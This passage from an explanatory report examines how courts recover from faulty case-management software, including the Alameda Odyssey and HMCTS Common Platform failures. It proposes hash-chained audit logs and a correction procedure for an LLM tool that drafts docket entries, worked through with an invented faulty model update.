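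Phasing by county limits how many people a new fault can reach, unless the fault is in a part that all the counties share, such as North Carolina's eWarrants. It also keeps the old system running until the last county switches, which leaves a way to go back, a benefit that officials rarely mention. While 96 counties still ran the old case software, returning the four pilot counties to it would have been hard but probably possible.

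None of the courts in these cases is known to have run its old and new systems in parallel for warrants or release orders, so the argument for doing so rests on reasoning rather than results. The nearest evidence comes from Montgomery County, Maryland, where reviewers logged hundreds of problems by comparing old and new versions of sample cases. Running both systems would also provide a fallback, because clerks would keep the old one up to date, but offices like Alameda's could not have spared the time for double entry.

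### Why courts did not go back

Judge Jacobson rejected Brendon Woods's demand in Alameda because no law set a 24-hour deadline, so he did not have to decide whether returning to the old system was practical. According to Woods and Denton, the court called the switch to Odyssey sad at the January 2017 hearing, because it had expected to need fewer staff and instead needed more.

By then, returning to CORPUS would have required a second data conversion. Clerks had entered six months of orders only in Odyssey, and someone would have had to map its codes back to those in CORPUS. This became harder with every week that the court used Odyssey.

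Other officials said that the old systems were failing. Nick Goodwin, the head of HMCTS, told the Public Accounts Committee that Common Platform was replacing software that had been in use for 20 years and was "very fragile". North Carolina's court director said much the same about the state's mainframes. In Shelby County the obstacle to going back was reportedly money. These explanations are plausible, but they came from people defending a purchase, who gave no failure rates for the old systems. Before launch, a court could test whether it can return to its old system and set a date after which it will no longer be able to.

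After the tribunal fault became public, Sackman, the justice minister, also told Parliament that there were no plans to pause court digitisation and that HMCTS investigates technical problems according to risk.

An LLM clerk tool that only proposes entries is easier to withdraw than a case management system, because staff can switch it off and type the entries themselves. This works only while the court still employs enough clerks who know the codes, and a court that bought the tool to cut staff will lose that fallback within a year or two. A court may also want to go back to an earlier model, but companies that sell access to models eventually retire old versions, so the contract should specify how long the previous version will stay available.

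### Correcting cases one at a time or all together

Lawyers' corrections to the record clearly worked for individual people arrested in Alameda, but came late. In the 19 recalled-warrant cases that the defenders listed, clients spent 54 extra days in jail. A judge ended one probation order on 27 December 2016, but the police database showed it until some time after 24 February.

The corrections also depended on the system that had produced the errors. Eric Cruz, the defendant named in the petition, asked the court in November 2016 to keep an accurate record of his case. According to Woods and Denton, the court's written record of that hearing left out this motion. Odyssey listed the hearing as a probation revocation hearing that had been cancelled because of "clerical error". The date never reached the database that police and lawyers used, which also did not show that Cruz had posted bail.

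Filing the same motion in about 2,200 cases made the court accept a list of errors as fact, which no single motion would have done, but it did not correct the records in all those cases.

Manual checks have succeeded when staff started with a complete list of possible errors. HMCTS had such a list for the undelivered notifications and went through each case with the other agencies, but its first check of benefit appeals covered only some recent cases.

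Routine checks miss many errors. HMCTS (2026) recorded 13,932 personal data incidents in 2025-26, up 22% in a year. It classed 502 as near misses, in which a check stopped the data from getting out. It found itself at fault in another 4,340, mostly because of staff errors. If HMCTS also caused the near misses, checks stopped about one in ten of its recorded errors. The true share could be higher, because staff who catch a mistake in time may not report it.

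Scanning old cases with software worked for the tribunals because the hidden documents were still in storage. The one appeal in which a judge confirmed that a missing document could have affected the outcome is evidence that such a scan can find harm.

Scanning cannot recover records that were never kept. In one Alameda case, the defendant came to court two dozen times between February and July 2016, but the digital file held no record of what the judge had ordered on any of those days. In some cases the transcript was missing too, and the defenders said that nobody could reconstruct what had happened. A court that throws away paper files or overwrites old data loses the chance to repair later mistakes.

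### Amending a docket without erasing it

Courts worked out how to correct records long before they had computers. When a clerk finds a wrong entry, they usually leave it in place and add a new, dated entry that identifies the error and gives the correct information. A reader can then see both the correct information and what police would have seen earlier, which matters to someone arrested before the correction.

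If the judge made an order but nobody recorded it, the court can issue an order *nunc pro tunc*, Latin for "now for then". Suppose a judge recalls a warrant on 3 March and the clerk forgets to enter it. Police arrest the defendant on the 10th. On the 12th the judge signs an order recording that the recall took effect on the 3rd. The order can't undo the two days in jail, but the record now shows that the warrant was no longer in force at the time of the arrest, which may help the defendant to claim damages or clear an arrest record.

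Judges may use nunc pro tunc ("now for then") orders only to record what actually happened. In 2020, in a case about the Catholic Archdiocese of San Juan, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal court could not use one to backdate its return of a case to Puerto Rico's courts. The Court wrote that a court "cannot make the record what it is not". A judge who forgot to recall a warrant last week can recall it today, but cannot backdate the recall.

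Odyssey did not follow this practice when it put a new judge's name on earlier hearings. Dates can cause similar trouble. Cruz's lawyer filed a motion on 30 September 2016, the date on the clerk's stamp, but Odyssey dated it 3 October, three days after the deadline. Storing both the filing date and the entry date would have avoided the confusion.

Software can follow the old rule with an append-only log, where programs can add lines but cannot change or delete existing ones. A correction is a new line that points to the old one. If Core Case Data had stored changes this way, an earlier line would still have contained the overwritten address.

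Someone with enough access could still alter the file behind the log. The common protection is to chain the lines together. A program computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the contents of each line plus the fingerprint of the line before:

fingerprint of line *n* = H(line *n*, fingerprint of line *n* − 1)

Each line of the log has a fingerprint, computed from the line's text and the previous line's fingerprint, that changes unpredictably if even one letter changes. If someone edits line 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controlled the whole log could recompute them all, so the court should send the latest fingerprint each evening to another body, such as the state auditor. The chain proves only that nobody has changed a line since, not that the line was true when someone wrote it.

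### A log for an LLM clerk tool

The table shows what such a log would need to contain, using an invented order that recalls a warrant and sets a new hearing. In this example, the tool has coded the order wrongly and a clerk has approved the coding.

| Field | Example | Use after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | Order signed on 9 June, page 1, with the file's fingerprint | Staff can read what the judge ordered |
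| Model version | The provider's exact version name | Staff can find every entry that version drafted |
| Instructions | Prompt 17, with the code table of 1 May | Engineers can tell a change in the model from a change the court made |
| Output | "Hearing rescheduled to 30 June" | Staff can see the draft as it was before any editing |
| Editor | None | Managers can count the errors that clerks caught |
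| Approver | The clerk's staff number | A supervisor can ask why the draft looked right |
| Times | Order 10.05, draft 10.20, approval 10.21, sending 10.22 | Staff can work out who relied on the entry, and when |
| Recipients | Police database and jail, with message numbers and confirmations | Staff know whom to correct |

The log has to hold the output itself, because running the model again may give a different answer. It also has to record the exact model version. Many providers offer a general name that always refers to their newest model, and a court that recorded only that name could not tell from its log when the model had changed.

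Courts are most likely to neglect the list of recipients because clerks don't need it for their own work. The log needs a separate field for the receiver's confirmation. Common Platform's record of sent notifications had no such field. Each message also needs one number that every system keeps, so that staff can trace an order from the courtroom to the jail. Nobody is known to have traced a single order along that path in Shelby County.

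The court's log covers only the systems the court sends records to directly. If the police database passes a warrant on to the national file, only the police can trace that copy, so they need a log too.

### Nine days with a faulty update

The invented court from the previous section uses a tool that drafts 2,000 entries a day. On Monday 1 June the provider updates the model. The new version handles most documents well, but it records only the hearing when an order both recalls a warrant and sets a new hearing. At the end of Thursday 11 June, the ninth working day on the new version, a clerk looks up a defendant and sees an active warrant that she remembers the judge recalling.

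The court first stops the damage from growing. It goes back to the previous version for ordinary filings, and clerks type all custody and warrant orders by hand until the check is over. It also stops all routine deletion of logs.

Next, staff search the log for the new version's name and find 18,000 entries. They then search the source documents for words such as "warrant", "release" and "bail". Filtering the entries by the code for warrant recalls would miss the affected orders, because the tool gave them a different code. Suppose the word search finds 900 documents, of which 120 recall a warrant.

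Clerks read those 120 orders first. At two minutes each, the work takes four hours, or one hour for four people. They find that 80 of the orders also set a hearing. According to the log, clerks had corrected 30 of those 80 drafts before approving them, so 50 recalled warrants are still active.

The other 780 custody and warrant documents take 26 hours to read. The old version redrafts the remaining 17,100 entries, and staff read only those where the two drafts differ. If 3% differ, staff read 513 entries, which takes about 17 hours. Both versions could have made the same mistake, so staff also read a random 300 of the entries where the drafts agree, which takes ten more hours. If they find no errors among the 300, the error rate in that group is probably below 1%.

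The whole check takes about 57 hours of reading. Without the log, the court would have to read all 18,000 documents, which would take 600 hours. Staff also need to compare the list of documents received with the list of entries made, because checking the entries alone would miss any document the tool skipped.

Notices should not wait for the whole check to finish. The order below puts people who are losing their liberty first.

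| Order | Who hears from the court | What the court tells them or asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The jail | Is anyone on this list in custody? Hold no one on these warrants |
| 2 | The police and the office that runs the warrant database | Remove the 50 warrants, and any copies in the national file, and confirm each removal |
| 3 | The judge on duty | Who has been arrested, and which orders need correcting |
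| 4 | The people named in the warrants, and their lawyers | What happened, when the court corrected it and how to claim for any harm |
| 5 | Prosecutors, probation officers and anyone else who received the entries | Which entries to replace |
| 6 | The provider, and other courts using the same model | Which kind of order sets off the fault |
| 7 | The public | How many people the fault affected, and how the court counted them |

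The court should make the first two calls on Thursday evening, before anyone has read all 120 orders. It can ask police to phone before making an arrest on any warrant in that group, then send the exact list an hour later.

Suppose officers have arrested two of the 50 people, and one is still in jail. Removing the warrant gets that person out, but the other has already paid bail and perhaps a towing fee, and both have an arrest on file. Software can list the people affected, but a person has to arrange refunds, provide letters that an employer would accept, and ask the police to mark or delete the arrest records.

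The check may also find a warrant that the tool wrongly recorded as recalled. A judge, rather than staff, should decide whether to reactivate it, since the person may have relied on the court's record.

### What the published guidance covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that organisations monitor AI systems after launch, plan for incidents and recovery, decide who may switch a system off, and tell affected communities about errors. That covers all three kinds of repair in principle, but the framework does not list what a log should contain. NIST's separate catalogue of security controls is more specific. Under it, a record should show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved. The catalogue is meant for any computer system, so a court would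 have to add the model version, the instructions and the recipients.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Suppliers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful arrest could qualify.

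Six months of logs would have been enough for Alameda, where the fault was found within weeks, but not for the 15 months of undelivered notifications, the hidden tribunal documents or Washington's release-date errors. The Act's definition of "corrective action" is also narrower than a court needs. A supplier must repair, withdraw or disable a faulty system and tell the organisations using it, but does not have to find the people whose records the system got wrong. A tool that only records warrants may fall outside the high-risk rules.

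The American court rules described earlier rely mainly on a person checking the output. HMCTS has more experience of recording incidents. Its annual report describes a staff reporting system called OPTIC, which gained extra validation steps during the year. HMCTS sorts the controls on its main risks by whether they detect, correct or prevent a problem, or tell staff what to do. At the time of the report, it was still building automated reports on data quality.

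HMCTS decided that it was not at fault in 8,680 of the year's closed incident cases, many of which arose because someone else had supplied an old address. From 2026-27 it will keep recording such cases internally but stop publishing them as personal data incidents, so the published total could fall by more than half without any improvement. In an answer carried by Parallel Parliament, the ministry also accepts that some lost or unprocessed documents go unrecorded because nobody complains about them.

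### Cost, privacy and logs that nobody reads

An audit log is cheap to store. If each entry takes 20 kilobytes, with the source documents kept elsewhere, 2,000 entries a day come to about 10 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. The main costs are connecting the log to older systems and paying the staff who use it. A small court could not build one alone, so the state should require the vendor to provide the log under the contract and to let the state keep its own copy.

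An audit log that copied every document would threaten privacy by creating a second store of victims' addresses and sealed cases, which insiders could misuse. In one of the five incidents that HMCTS reported to the data protection regulator in 2025-26, a member of staff looked at a case file without a proper reason. The log should therefore point to documents instead of copying them, and it should record who opens it. The AI model's instructions and output may still contain names, so the court can store this text separately. When a judge seals or expunges a case, staff can then delete it and leave a line saying that an entry once existed.

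Clerks may also fear that managers will use the log to measure how fast they work. That fear could make the records worse, because a clerk worried about a speed target will approve drafts faster. The court should agree with staff in advance to use approval times to study errors, not to rank people.

How long to keep a log depends on how long the logged entry can do harm. An ordinary warrant can stay in the national police file for years, so its log entry should last as long as the warrant does, plus the time the law allows for a lawsuit. Logs for a change of address could be deleted much sooner.

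The strongest objection to audit trails is that people often don't read them. HMCTS had error reports throughout the notification fault, and Washington's IT records twice showed the repair as finished when it was not. According to the BBC, investigators of the tribunal fault used incident logs to reconstruct what had happened, but only years after engineers first warned of the problem.

The daily comparisons described earlier find errors, and staff then use the log to identify the people to call. A log that nobody has ever used may lack a field that staff need, and a court can check for this with a drill every few months. A supervisor picks a model version and a date, and staff have an hour to list every warrant entry that version drafted that day and every agency that received one.
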